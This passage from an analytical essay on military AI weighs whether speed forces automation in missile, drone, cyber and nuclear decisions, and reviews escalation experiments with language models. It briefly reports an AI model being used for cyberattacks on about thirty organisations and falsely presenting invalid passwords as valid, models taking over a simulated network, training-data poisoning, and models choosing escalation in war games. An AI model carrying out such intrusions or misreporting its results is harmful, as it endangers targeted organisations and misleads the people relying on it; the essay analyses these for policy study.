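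Hegseth's orders show that he is willing to loosen testing and other requirements for speed. He wants the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release. He lists testing and certification among the areas in which officials must remove "blockers", and he sets up a board that can waive any requirement not written into law. But the commissioners had based their confidence in American autonomous weapons on the department's rigorous testing and review. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticises the strategy for measuring success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability. That is a little unfair, since Hegseth also asks for measures of "mission impact", but he does require monthly reports on deployment speed.

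The strategy also covers much more than defence against fast attacks. One of its seven leading projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Commanders don't have to plan a campaign in seconds, so the need to stop incoming missiles can't justify that project, though a general wish to outpace China might.

Statements from Russia and China support the first premise, that rivals will go ahead with military AI. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a Harvard study group, quotes Vladimir Putin's prediction that whoever leads in AI will "become the ruler of the world". It also reports that in 2020 China made "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and other advanced technology, an official part of its plan to modernise its armed forces by 2035. Both show ambition, but neither amounts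 to a claim that a country without AI cannot defend itself, and in 2022 China gave the United Nations a position paper that stressed safety and control.

Michael Klare thinks that American claims about rivals deserve suspicion. In The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, he compared the commissioners' warnings about China with Cold War talk of weapons "gaps", and urged Congress to ask whether AI will really decide future battles. History supports his suspicion. In the late 1950s American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but satellite photographs in 1961 showed that it had only a handful. The computing firms with seats on the commission also stood to gain from more government spending on AI. But Soviet missiles did become a serious threat some years later, and people who stand to gain from a conclusion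 are sometimes right. Klare's criticism is a good reason to discount what the commissioners said about China's progress, but it doesn't affect arguments based on how quickly a missile can reach a ship.

### How much time a defender has

A missile that skims the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is close. A radar can first detect it at about 4.12 × (√*h* + √*m*) kilometres, where *h* and *m* are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. A radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 km away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives about 90 seconds later, and at 900 metres per second it arrives in about 30 seconds.

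The crew cannot use all of that time to decide. Suppose the radar needs 5 seconds to confirm that the object is real, and the captain wants to destroy it at least 5 km away. An interceptor averaging 800 metres per second takes about 6 seconds to fly that far.

| Speed of the missile | Time from first sight to impact | Time left for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 93 seconds | 65 seconds |
| 900 m/s | 31 seconds | 14 seconds |

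A well-trained officer can make a simple choice in 14 seconds. She has little chance of checking whether the computer has identified the object correctly, and if four missiles arrive together, she has the same 14 seconds for all of them. There is no time for a second shot after a miss unless someone has already fired the first.

These figures depend heavily on the radar's height. At 9,000 metres, in an aircraft, the same radar has a horizon of about 400 km, which gives more than seven minutes' warning even against the faster missile. That is an upper limit, since a radar may not detect a small missile so far away. Still, placing sensors higher would remove part of the apparent need for faster decisions, although a ship without aircraft overhead has to rely on the radar on its own mast.

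A large enough attack can overwhelm a defence even when each target is slow. If 40 drones arrive over two minutes and an operator needs 20 seconds to engage each one, one operator can engage six, so the defence needs seven operators. With only three, 22 drones get through without anyone firing at them. If 400 drones arrived in the same two minutes, the defence would need 67 operators, who would also have to avoid firing at the same drones as each other.

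A defender could plausibly field seven operators, and may need fewer. A drone flying at 50 metres per second takes more than nine minutes to cover 28 km. If the defenders have weapons that reach that far and start firing as soon as the drones appear, two operators can handle all 40. The second premise is therefore true of fast missiles seen late and of very large attacks at short range. Against slower or smaller attacks, a defender can often replace automation with longer-range weapons or more crew.

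### Weapons that already fire on their own

Armies and navies accepted this reasoning long before modern AI. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2021) describes 28 air defence systems that at least sixty states have operated, many of them with an automatic mode. The Russian AK-630M, a naval gun that entered service in 1979, reportedly needs no human supervision, and China's navy uses a nearly identical weapon. Watts and Bode warn that much of their information comes from manufacturers' advertising and that the real capabilities are often secret. Even so, rivals fielded automatic air defences decades ago, so the argument for having them does not depend on a prediction that rivals will.

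The American equivalent, Phalanx, is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that the US Navy first deployed in 1980. Navies had begun to take low-flying missiles more seriously after Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* in 1967. In automatic mode, the gun's search radar picks up a missile about 10 miles (16 km) away, and the software gives it a priority. A second radar locks on at about 5 miles. The gun opens fire at about 2 miles, keeps firing until it has dealt with the missile, then turns to the next one. A missile flying at 900 metres per second would come within the gun's range about 14 seconds after it was first detected and hit the ship less than four seconds later. According to the U.S. Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), the system also assesses for itself whether it has destroyed the target.

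Other systems in the catalogue are similarly quick. The Dutch Goalkeeper gun reportedly reacts in 5 to 6 seconds, and Russia's Tor-M1 missile system in 5 to 8. Britain's Rapier, which was mainly a defence against aircraft, also reportedly reacted in about 6 seconds, even though an operator had to keep the target in the crosshairs with a joystick. A person can therefore be part of a fast reaction to one visible target. The case for removing that person is much stronger when there are several targets or the targets are missiles.

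Two incidents at sea show how much can depend on the last few seconds before a missile hits. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the US frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. The ship's Phalanx was on standby and never fired, and 37 sailors died. The wrong setting was only part of the failure, because the crew also didn't detect the missiles until moments before the first one struck. In January 2024 the destroyer *Gravely* used its Phalanx to shoot down a missile from Yemen's Houthi movement that had come within about a mile of the ship. At 300 metres per second, the missile was about five seconds away.

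Aegis, the system on the *Vincennes*, works at longer range and usually leaves more to its crew. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025), an article for the US Navy, describes how the computer merges data from several sensors into one track and calculates where to intercept the target, while operators choose the weapon. Aegis can also work automatically against cruise missiles.

The history of the Patriot air defence system gives the best evidence of what happens without automation. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, who worked on the system for 35 years as a US Army psychologist, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an engineer told him the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard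 had to fight in near-empty space during a nuclear war, when a mistaken shot would hardly have mattered. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly jets. When the army introduced it in 1984, its guidance was not to use the automatic mode.

In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, and Patriot crews switched their systems to automatic. Hawley writes that intercepting such missiles is too complex and too quick for a person to take part in each step. After the accidental shootdowns of 2003, the US Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Hawley thinks this effectively removed Patriot from the war, because there is often no time to ask for approval when a ballistic missile is on its way. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Hawley's judgment that Patriot could hardly do this job without automation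 carries weight because he is a severe critic of how the army used it.

Defenders who see a missile several minutes before it lands can still choose whether to involve a person in the decision to fire. Israel's Arrow system, which intercepts ballistic missiles at longer ranges, is an example. Early reports described a system that left that decision to officers, and the manufacturer now advertises both an automated mode and one with a person in the loop.

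Only some of this evidence for automation also supports AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington group that campaigns for AI regulation, points out that the older versions of Aegis and Patriot follow fixed rules that engineers can trace. A country could ban every program that learns from data and still keep its Phalanx guns. Learning software helps most where fixed rules work badly, such as in telling a small drone from a bird. Watermolen reports that the navy uses machine learning to filter clutter out of radar data, and considers it particularly valuable against cheap drones, but gives no figures for how much it helps.

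### Drones and interceptors in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best test of whether a defender can cope with large numbers of incoming weapons. On the night of 6 to 7 September 2025, by the Ukrainian air force's count, Russia launched 810 drones and decoys and 13 missiles. The air force said it shot down or jammed 747 of the drones and decoys, about 92%, but only 4 of the missiles. These are one side's figures, and outsiders cannot fully check them. If they are roughly right, the hundreds of slow drones were easier to stop than the few fast missiles.

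Ukraine did this largely with people. Crews on trucks fired machine guns, other units jammed the drones' navigation, and pilots and missile batteries shot down many of the others. The attack was also spread over a night and a large country. If it lasted ten hours, Ukraine faced about 80 drones an hour, or about three every two minutes, compared with 40 every two minutes in the earlier example, although an attacker can concentrate its drones on one city.

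Cost has been at least as hard a problem as time. A Patriot interceptor costs around $4 million, while the Iranian-designed Shahed, Russia's main long-range attack drone, is estimated to cost about $20,000 to $50,000. Ukraine has responded with small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars and ram the attacker or explode next to it. According to Ukrainian commanders, these accounted for more than 70% of the Shaheds brought down around Kyiv in February 2026. A pilot on the ground usually steers the interceptor by video, and some models have software that takes over for the final approach.

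So a country can hold off mass drone attacks with very little AI, but it needs a lot of pilots. Suppose one interception attempt takes ten minutes of a pilot's time and half the attempts fail. Stopping 80 drones over one city in an hour would then take about 160 attempts, which would require 27 pilots working without a break. If software let each pilot supervise three interceptors at once, nine would be enough. That is a large reduction for a country short of soldiers, and it grows with the size of the attack. But it supports only the claim that AI reduces the number of pilots needed, which is weaker than the third premise, that only AI can stop such attacks.

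Jamming is a stronger reason to use AI, because a drone that depends on a radio link becomes useless when the enemy drowns out the signal. ARI, which wants tighter limits on autonomous weapons, calls this the strongest operational case for autonomy. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that software that guides an attack drone to its target raises its hit rate from 10 to 20% to around 70 to 80%. If that is even half right, an army without such software would need about twice as many drones for the same effect. Russia and Ukraine also avoid jamming without AI, by controlling drones through a thin fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind them. The cable limits how far the drone can fly, and it can snag or break.

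The 2026 war between the United States and Iran is weaker evidence that defence requires AI. It is the best-known case of AI speeding up a campaign, but the stronger side was using AI to attack, so the war doesn't show how a country under attack would have fared without AI.

### Attack and defence in computer networks

In cyber conflict both sides already work through software, and the evidence that attackers gain from AI has grown quickly. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its AI model, Claude, to attack about thirty organisations. By the company's account, Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, often at several requests a second, and the group broke into a small number of the targets. Claude also presented some passwords as valid when they were not. Anthropic has an interest in appearing both powerful and vigilant, and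 it published little that would let outsiders check its account.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested such abilities more systematically. It built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. With the same computing budget, a model released in August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps, and one released in February 2026 completed 9.8. In April 2026 the institute reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no defenders to notice an intruder and respond, so the tests don't show that such a model could take over a well-guarded military network. But a defender whose 2024 plans assumed that AI could manage only the first step or two would have been badly wrong by 2026.

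AI helps defenders too. In April 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that one new version fixed 271 security flaws that the same Claude model had found. Defenders can do this work before any attack, without relying on a machine to make split-second decisions. It is urgent because attackers can use similar models to look for the same flaws. An organisation with only human reviewers would probably find fewer flaws, and more slowly.

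Once an intruder is inside a network, software can disconnect an infected computer faster than any person could. If the software is wrong, someone loses access to a machine for an hour. The third premise is closer to true in cyber defence than anywhere else, because few defences other than AI can search millions of lines of code. Keeping the most important systems off the internet helps, but an air force cannot run all its logistics offline.

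The speed of a cyberattack is a reason to automate the defence of a network, but not to automate retaliation. Establishing who was behind an intrusion usually takes days or weeks, and the network is no less protected if the government waits for the answer before striking back.

### Other ways to survive an attack

A defender can protect its forces without shooting down every incoming weapon, by spreading them out, hiding them, putting them under concrete or giving the enemy false targets. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Air Defense Focus Shifts* reports that American air defence troops are applying a lesson from recent operations, including their work with Ukraine. They are working with the manufacturer, Raytheon, on cables up to three times longer, so that the parts of a battery can stand further apart and one hit does not destroy them all. A writer for CIMSEC, a forum on naval affairs, recommends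 that the navy stock radar reflectors, inflatable decoys and small jammers for a war with China, since it could store them cheaply in peacetime and bring them out in a crisis.

These measures work against fast missiles as well as slow ones, since a decoy needs no reaction time. They are least useful for things that cannot move or hide, such as power stations and cities. Attackers with better image recognition may also learn to ignore inflatable aircraft. The more a defender relies on cheap passive measures, the less damage it suffers if its automatic weapons fail. A sensible defender would probably combine the two, but the third premise makes a stronger claim than that.

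The fourth premise, that a country without such defences faces defeat or coercion, also depends on the country. A nuclear-armed state could lose much of its navy to drones and still deter an invasion by threatening retaliation, though that threat is hard to believe as a response to a minor raid. Some weaker forces also win by outlasting a better-equipped enemy, as the Taliban did, but they were out of power for twenty years, which no government would plan for. The premise is most plausible for countries such as Taiwan or Estonia, which have no nuclear weapons and a much larger neighbour. Even they might be better protected by extra interceptors or allied troops than by better software.

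### Fooling the defence

A defence that depends on AI also gives the enemy something new to attack, and ARI lists several ways to do so. Researchers have put a few pieces of tape on a stop sign and made an image-recognition program read it as a speed limit. Someone who can tamper with a program's training data may be able to make it mistake one kind of vehicle for another without the operators noticing. An intelligence service has the time and money to look for such weaknesses, and good reason to wait until the first day of a war to exploit them.

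The software may also fail without enemy interference. ARI reports that Maven had been trained to recognise objects mainly on images of the Middle East and Afghanistan. When the Americans tried to use it to track refugees after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it was of little use until they had collected satellite images of Ukraine and retrained it. An army under attack may not have time to do this.

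But older machines can be fooled too, and so can people. During the 1991 Gulf War, the frigate *Jarrett* had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode while helping to protect the battleship *Missouri* from an Iraqi missile. The gun fired at the cloud of metal strips that the *Missouri* had released to confuse the missile, and some rounds hit the battleship. Five years later, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. The gun was under manual control, and investigators found that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire too early.

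The possibility of deception therefore does not show that a defender would be better off without AI. Suppose that ten missiles are coming and that a defence normally stops eight. If the enemy has found a trick that halves the number stopped, six missiles hit instead of two, but all ten would hit without the defence. The comparison changes if the defender has given up its decoys and spare crews because it trusted the software. It also changes when a mistake can do much more harm than a wasted shot at metal strips, for example when a program's false warning leads a government to believe it is under attack.

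### Which decisions the argument covers

The argument holds when an attack is too fast or too large for people to handle, a machine can recognise it reliably enough, and a wrong response would do little damage beyond the battle. Close-in missile defence usually meets all three conditions, provided that commanders keep friendly and civilian aircraft out of the line of fire. They make the important decision before the gun fires, when they choose where and when to switch on its automatic mode.

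People who disagree about military AI in general mostly accept this. ARI wants Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before a weapon attacks on its own, but it would exempt defences that have no time for the delay. A missile flying at 900 metres per second covers 4.5 of the 28 km in five seconds. The NSCAI commissioners supported military AI but wanted the decision to use nuclear weapons to stay with people, so neither side applies a general rule for or against AI.

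Decisions to start or widen a war fail the first condition. A ship's crew may have 14 seconds to stop a missile, but their government can wait until the next morning to decide whether to bomb the port it came from, and can ask more questions first. If the automatic defences have worked, it will also have fewer deaths to avenge. The hardest case is when a government wants to destroy the enemy's launchers before they fire again. It may describe this as defence, and speed does help, because launchers move. But the strike also widens the war, and it can't be undone if it was a mistake.

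The list below ranks military functions by how well the argument applies to them.

| Military function | Does the argument hold? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Last-moment defence of ships and bases against missiles | Yes, for automation | Crews may have only seconds, though systems with fixed rules already do much of the work |
| Interception of short-range ballistic missiles | Yes, for automation | Patriot crews often have no time to authorise each shot |
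| Finding software flaws and isolating infected computers | Yes, for AI | Attackers use AI to look for the same flaws, and most mistakes are easy to reverse |
| Defence against mass drone attacks | In part | Ukraine stops most drones with people and cheap interceptors, but AI would save many pilots |
| Drones that have to work under jamming | In part | AI guidance seems to raise the rate of hits, and fibre-optic cable can replace it at shorter ranges |
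| Interception of long-range missiles | In part | Officers may have minutes, and some systems leave the decision to them |
| Intelligence and warning | In part | People cannot watch all the data, but they usually have time to check what the software finds |
| Choosing targets and planning campaigns | In part | The faster side may gain an advantage, but no incoming attack forces an answer within seconds |
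| Striking launchers on enemy territory | In part | Launchers move quickly, but a strike can widen the war |
| Retaliating for a cyberattack | No | Identifying the attacker takes far longer than the attack, and waiting leaves the network no less protected |
| Deciding to start or widen a war | No | The need for quick defence does not create a need for a quick political decision |
| Deciding to use nuclear weapons | No | Even a short warning leaves minutes, and a mistake could be catastrophic |

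## The view that AI could make crises safer, or change little

Governments can leave decisions about nuclear use to people and still use software to help them. A president with ten minutes to respond to a missile alarm would decide better if a program had already traced it to a faulty sensor. Some analysts therefore expect AI to make crises safer, while others think it will change less than its promoters or critics believe.

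Most writing on AI and nuclear weapons is more pessimistic. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) used a chatbot to search for work published since 2022 and found the several hundred results mainly negative. This is a rough way to survey a field, but Lin has no obvious reason to exaggerate how negative the critics are, since he and Slovic wrote one of the warnings. He considers the fears reasonable but thinks they cover only a small part of the subject.

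In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) sets out the optimists' case in detail, although he only partly shares it. He is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked on emerging military capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024. This gave him firsthand knowledge of how it handles new systems, but may also incline him to think well of it.

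### Fewer false alarms

An early-warning system has to tell an attacking missile from a space launch, sunlight on clouds or a fault in its own equipment. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for a Washington arms-control group, describes several ways AI could help. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or look for odd patterns in a sensor's readings that suggest a malfunction.

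The gain could be large. If the sensor in the earlier example had a false alarm rate ten times lower, it would give one false alarm in about 270 years instead of one in 27. But leaders would have more reason to believe a false alarm when it came, because the chance that an alarm in quiet times is real would rise from 9% to about 50%.

The main difficulty is that, as Horowitz points out, developers would have to train such software on simulated attacks because there are no real ones to learn from. This matters less for recognizing a single rocket, since satellites have recorded many test launches and space launches. But a program can't learn from experience what hundreds of rockets look like at once, or what the sensors would show in the first hours of a war.

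Lin objects that an AI system combining all the warning sensors would almost certainly have taken the test scenario of November 1979 for a real attack. A realistic exercise contains the data that a real attack would produce, so someone has to look beyond the data to recognize the exercise. But the officers in Colorado found the mistake by checking the raw signals from satellites and radars, which showed no missiles. A program connected directly to those sensors could have made the same check, while one that received its data from the computer running the test would have reported an attack, as the displays did.

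This suggests that AI could make crises safer only if evidence can also reach people without passing through the software. The United States already tries to confirm an attack with two kinds of sensor. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Depp and Scharre (2024) ask whether it should also require two AI systems with different algorithms and different training data. A second system would help against a flaw in one program, but less if both developers had made the same guesses about what an attack looks like.

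The wording of a warning matters too. Depp and Scharre imagine a program that scans images for signs that a missile is being fuelled. An analyst who sees the warning "fueling" may look for more information, but "preparing to launch" adds a conclusion about the enemy's plans that the images may not support.

### More time for leaders

Faster analysis can give leaders more time to think. Suppose a missile from a submarine will arrive in ten minutes, detecting and assessing it takes four, and sending an order takes three. The president then has three minutes to decide. If software cuts detection and assessment to one minute, the president has six. Horowitz thinks the extra time could ease the pressure to act on a false warning, because people under less pressure reason more carefully.

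But a government may use the time AI saves to act sooner. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who told the Senate in 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", under human authority. Cotton may have meant only that staff would prepare the president's options faster. Peters also quotes John Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warning that much faster nuclear decisions could do more harm than good.

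The argument that AI gives leaders more time to check a warning holds for a country waiting to see whether it is under attack, but not for one thinking of attacking first. When missiles are already on their way, their arrival sets the deadline for ordering retaliation. As long as the order gets out in time, a president gains little by giving it six minutes before they land instead of three, and so has good reason to spend the extra minutes checking. A government that wants to destroy enemy missiles before they leave the ground has no such deadline, and every minute it saves improves its chances.

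Staffing cuts can also offset the benefit of the time saved. Horowitz mentions that countries which trust their warning software might employ fewer watch officers. The assessment would then arrive earlier, but fewer people would be available to question it. Lin argues more generally that nobody can judge AI in nuclear command apart from the rest of a country's nuclear posture. A state that plans to absorb an attack before it retaliates gains little from three extra minutes, because it never had to decide so quickly.

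Soviet planners tried a more drastic way of giving leaders time. Depp and Scharre describe how Perimeter, the "dead hand" system from the 1980s, reportedly works. Once someone has activated it, its sensors look for signs of a nuclear attack. If they find any, the system waits a set period for a signal from senior commanders, and if none comes, it passes launch authority to a fairly junior officer. In theory, Soviet leaders could take their time over a doubtful warning, since retaliation would follow even if they died. But if a sensor error coincided with a communications failure, the decision might be left to one officer. Accounts differ on how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it, but a Russian official called it "combat ready" in 2011. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) consider using such automation for a different purpose,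 to make nuclear threats more effective.

### Caution that comes from distrust

People who distrust a machine hesitate to act on its output, and may also hesitate to buy it. Horowitz argues that leaders want to control escalation themselves and dislike limiting their own options, and that armed forces want weapons that work. Both have reason to keep unreliable software away from nuclear weapons. He reports that the difficulty of validating AI for critical systems has been a major obstacle to the American military adopting it.

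General Robin Rand showed this caution about the B-21, a new American bomber that will be able to fly without a crew. In 2016, when he commanded the US Air Force's nuclear forces, he said he wanted people on board, particularly when it carried nuclear weapons. Depp and Scharre point out that this was his own preference, not official policy, so a successor could take a different view.

Distrust can have this effect only if leaders know that the software is unreliable and feel safe enough to do without it. Horowitz doubts that they will know at first. He expects people to trust many technologies too much during an early period of hype, then too little, before expectations match performance. The danger is greatest during the hype. The AI strategy that Hegseth signed in January 2026 includes a board for waiving requirements and a 30-day target for new models. This suggests that much of the Pentagon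 is now in the hype period, though it does not show that the people in charge of nuclear weapons are.

Horowitz thinks that how safe leaders feel depends mostly on how confident they are that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. The United States can wait for better software. North Korea or Pakistan might take more risks with automation, because they have more reason to fear losing their weapons in such a strike. He adds that autocrats may prefer machines to soldiers who might disobey them. Russia has reportedly been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Horowitz admits that this is a large exception to his claim that most countries will avoid such weapons.

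Distrust can also do harm. A president who dismisses everything the software reports will ignore it when it correctly identifies an alarm as false, and so lose the main benefit of better warning. Horowitz recognises this problem but thinks a little too much distrust may be useful in missile warning as a guard against automation bias. That is right when the software reports an attack, but distrust makes the mistake worse when the generals wrongly believe there is an attack and the software reports none.

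### Foreseeing how a rival will respond

Peters, of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, wants humans to keep making every decision about nuclear use. But in this article, first published in RealClearDefense in August 2026, he also argues that the Pentagon should use AI to predict how an enemy would react. In his invented example, American planners consider destroying a Chinese naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. The model estimates a 68% chance that China would respond with large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance that it would do nothing, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these estimates as one input among several.

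The best reason to want a program that predicts a rival's responses is that people can misjudge a rival as badly as Washington misjudged China in Korea in 1950. A program that kept listing Chinese intervention as a possible response, with the evidence for it, might have made the staff reconsider, even if its probabilities were inaccurate.

Peters asks for numbers as well as a list, and the numbers would be very hard to check. Telling a 10% risk from a 20% risk with reasonable confidence would require data on around 70 comparable attacks, and there have been none. As AI Frontiers points out, there is no training data for fighting a nuclear war. Human experts have the same problem, but people know that a general who calls a nuclear reply "unlikely" is giving an opinion, whereas they may mistake a figure of 10% for a measurement.

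Peters concludes that if AI can predict an enemy's reactions better than people can, it is irresponsible not to use it. This is hard to dispute, but nobody has shown that AI predicts them better. Lin advises preferring uses of AI that have clear standards of success and allow time for human review. Planning before a war allows plenty of time for review. The lack of a clear standard is the greater problem, because if a plan is never carried out, nobody can check whether the forecast was right.

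An accurate forecast would help a government avoid crossing a threshold by mistake, but it could also make deliberate escalation more attractive. Peters also wants the model to show how far the United States could go without provoking a nuclear response, and which of several nuclear strikes would be most likely to end a war. A president who trusted the answers might go further than one who had to guess.

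### Reasons to expect little change

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that AI will change the character of statecraft but not its nature, since governments will still combine diplomacy, economic pressure and threats of force. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, also sees a lot of hype in predictions that AI will transform deterrence. These general doubts are weak evidence, but there are more specific reasons to expect the effect to be small.

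*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, concludes that the use of AI in an attack does not by itself raise or lower the threshold for using nuclear weapons. The threshold depends on the target, the physical damage and the number of casualties. In a workshop held with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, experts considered responses to an AI-enabled drone attack in the Baltic region large enough to overwhelm the defences. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They thought that a nuclear explosion to disable the drones' electronics would be highly escalatory and politically unacceptable for NATO.

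The conclusion is plausible and fits Russia's nuclear doctrine, which mentions drones whether or not they use AI. The workshop is weaker support because the experts ranked responses to one kind of attack and did not compare it with the same attack by remotely piloted drones. They were also considering what NATO would do, which is a poor guide to what Moscow would do.

Kunertova still thinks AI carries risks, because its speed and opacity leave more room for human error and misperception. Even if a threshold stays where it is, accidents and misunderstandings may make it easier to cross. She proposes that NATO agree on its thresholds in advance and authorize commanders beforehand to act when time is short. This could prevent paralysis in a fast attack, but an officer may then take a step that governments would have wanted to discuss.

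There are also physical reasons to think that nuclear forces will stay hard to destroy. Horowitz points out that a mobile missile launcher can move after it is found and before a weapon arrives. At 60 km an hour, a launcher spotted half an hour ago could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres. An attacker would have to follow it continuously and redirect the weapon in flight. Submarines are harder still to target, because small underwater drones have limited power and signals travel poorly through water.

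The attacker also needs to find and destroy nearly everything. Suppose it has a 99% chance of destroying each enemy missile, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. The chance of destroying all of 300 missiles is then 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and on average three survive. With 30 missiles, the chance is about 74%. This supports the SIPRI researchers' view that small arsenals are in more danger, though a single flaw in the attacker's software could make many attempts fail together and save even a small force.

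Political scientist Sam Winter-Levy argues in an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that the outcome of bargaining between nuclear powers depends less on who has more weapons than on who is more willing to risk nuclear war. If so, AI that wins battles would bring less political advantage than its buyers expect, though a government that overestimates the advantage may still act on it.

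AI can also help the side that is hiding. CNAS (2025) recommended that the United States invest in AI to defend its satellites and networks, partly to give enemies less incentive to attack them. Horowitz suggests that a country with few nuclear weapons might feel safer if some were on uncrewed aircraft or submarines that could stay out for months. Depp and Scharre strongly oppose this because the United States has lost control of drones before. Iran obtained a stealth drone in 2011 after American operators lost contact with it, and in 2017 a small army drone flew more than 600 miles from Arizona to Denver.

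### Depp and Scharre two years later

In January 2024 Depp and Scharre argued that AI in nuclear operations could reduce the risk of war through better warning and more resilient forces, or increase it through unreliable automation. They worried that without formal agreements, states would gradually automate. They wanted the Pentagon to explain what its promise of a human "in the loop" meant in practice, and they hoped Russia and China would accept human control over nuclear use, as Britain and France had.

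Scharre and Depp write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continues on the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems, but the department is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and has used AI in the war with Iran. They also report "modest progress" on human control, because China publicly agreed with the United States in November 2024 that people must keep control of nuclear weapons.

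These answers reflect new events more than new opinions. Scharre and Depp present China's statement as a step they had called for, and they still think much work remains on what human control means. But AI now seems to be spreading fastest in a different area. Their 2024 article was mainly about software inside nuclear command, while by 2026 most of the activity was in conventional operations, which could still lead to a nuclear crisis.

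Scharre and Depp describe nuclear AI as one concern among many for the department, so its slow pace may be a matter of priorities and doesn't prove that distrust makes governments careful. If priorities are the cause, the delay could end when they change.

### What each side has to assume

Horowitz objects that pessimists make "strong negative assumptions" about how governments will respond to uncertainty. Anyone who argues that better software could lead to an accidental nuclear war usually has to assume that a government will automate its warning system before the software is ready, remove the people who might catch a mistake, or train them so poorly that they believe whatever the system shows them. Governments could make these choices, but they have strong reasons not to.

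This is a good criticism of predictions about fully automated warning. It is weaker against the argument that AI will leave less time to decide, because it isn't foolish for an army to keep up with a faster rival. Horowitz replies that nuclear war plans already account for sudden conventional defeat, but he accepts that fast fighting could still threaten nuclear forces that share command systems with conventional ones.

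Optimists about military AI assume as much as pessimists do. For AI to make crises safer, the software would have to work in entirely new situations, leaders would have to use the minutes they gain to think, and officials would have to trust the software neither too much nor too little. All this would have to hold in countries with very different governments and fears. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states had a 95% chance of adopting AI carefully, and their choices were independent, there would still be about a 37% chance that at least one did not. But one state's carelessness would not necessarily cause a war, and careful people without AI also make mistakes.

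Horowitz himself says it is too early to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability. Of the developments since 2024, Hegseth's willingness to waive requirements counts against the assumption that armed forces always insist on thorough testing, while the slow adoption of AI in nuclear operations fits that assumption better.

Governments could test some of these assumptions without waiting for a crisis. They could run new warning software on recordings of old false alarms, including types its developers had never seen, and count how many it identified as false. They could also run exercises in which leaders received an assessment three minutes sooner than usual, and see whether they used the extra time to ask more questions or just decided sooner.

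## Do language models escalate when they choose?

Exercises with real officials are slow and expensive, so most researchers instead give a language model (an AI system trained on text that answers in words) an invented crisis and record what it chooses. One premise of the case against military AI is that the advice of such systems favours acting, and these experiments test it more directly than any accident from the 1980s can.

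Whether language models escalate depends heavily on the experiment's set-up. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recommended a nuclear launch in nearly every run of one experiment, but recommended nuclear use in almost none of its answers in another.

### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) simulated eight fictional countries, all played by the same language model. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and a language model then described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. They started the simulations from a calm world, an invasion or a cyberattack, and ran each one ten times. They scored each action from −2, for steps such as disarmament, to 60, for nuclear escalation.

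According to the summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), all five models escalated at first and none reduced tension over the 14 days. The models also tended to build up arms, and their sudden jumps in escalation were unpredictable. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare. The scoring requires thirty acts of disarmament to offset one nuclear strike, so a model can have a high average escalation score even if it chooses peaceful actions most of the time.

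GPT-4-Base escalated most and was the only model whose developer had not trained it on people's ratings of its answers. This suggests that such training makes models more restrained, though one model is weak evidence.

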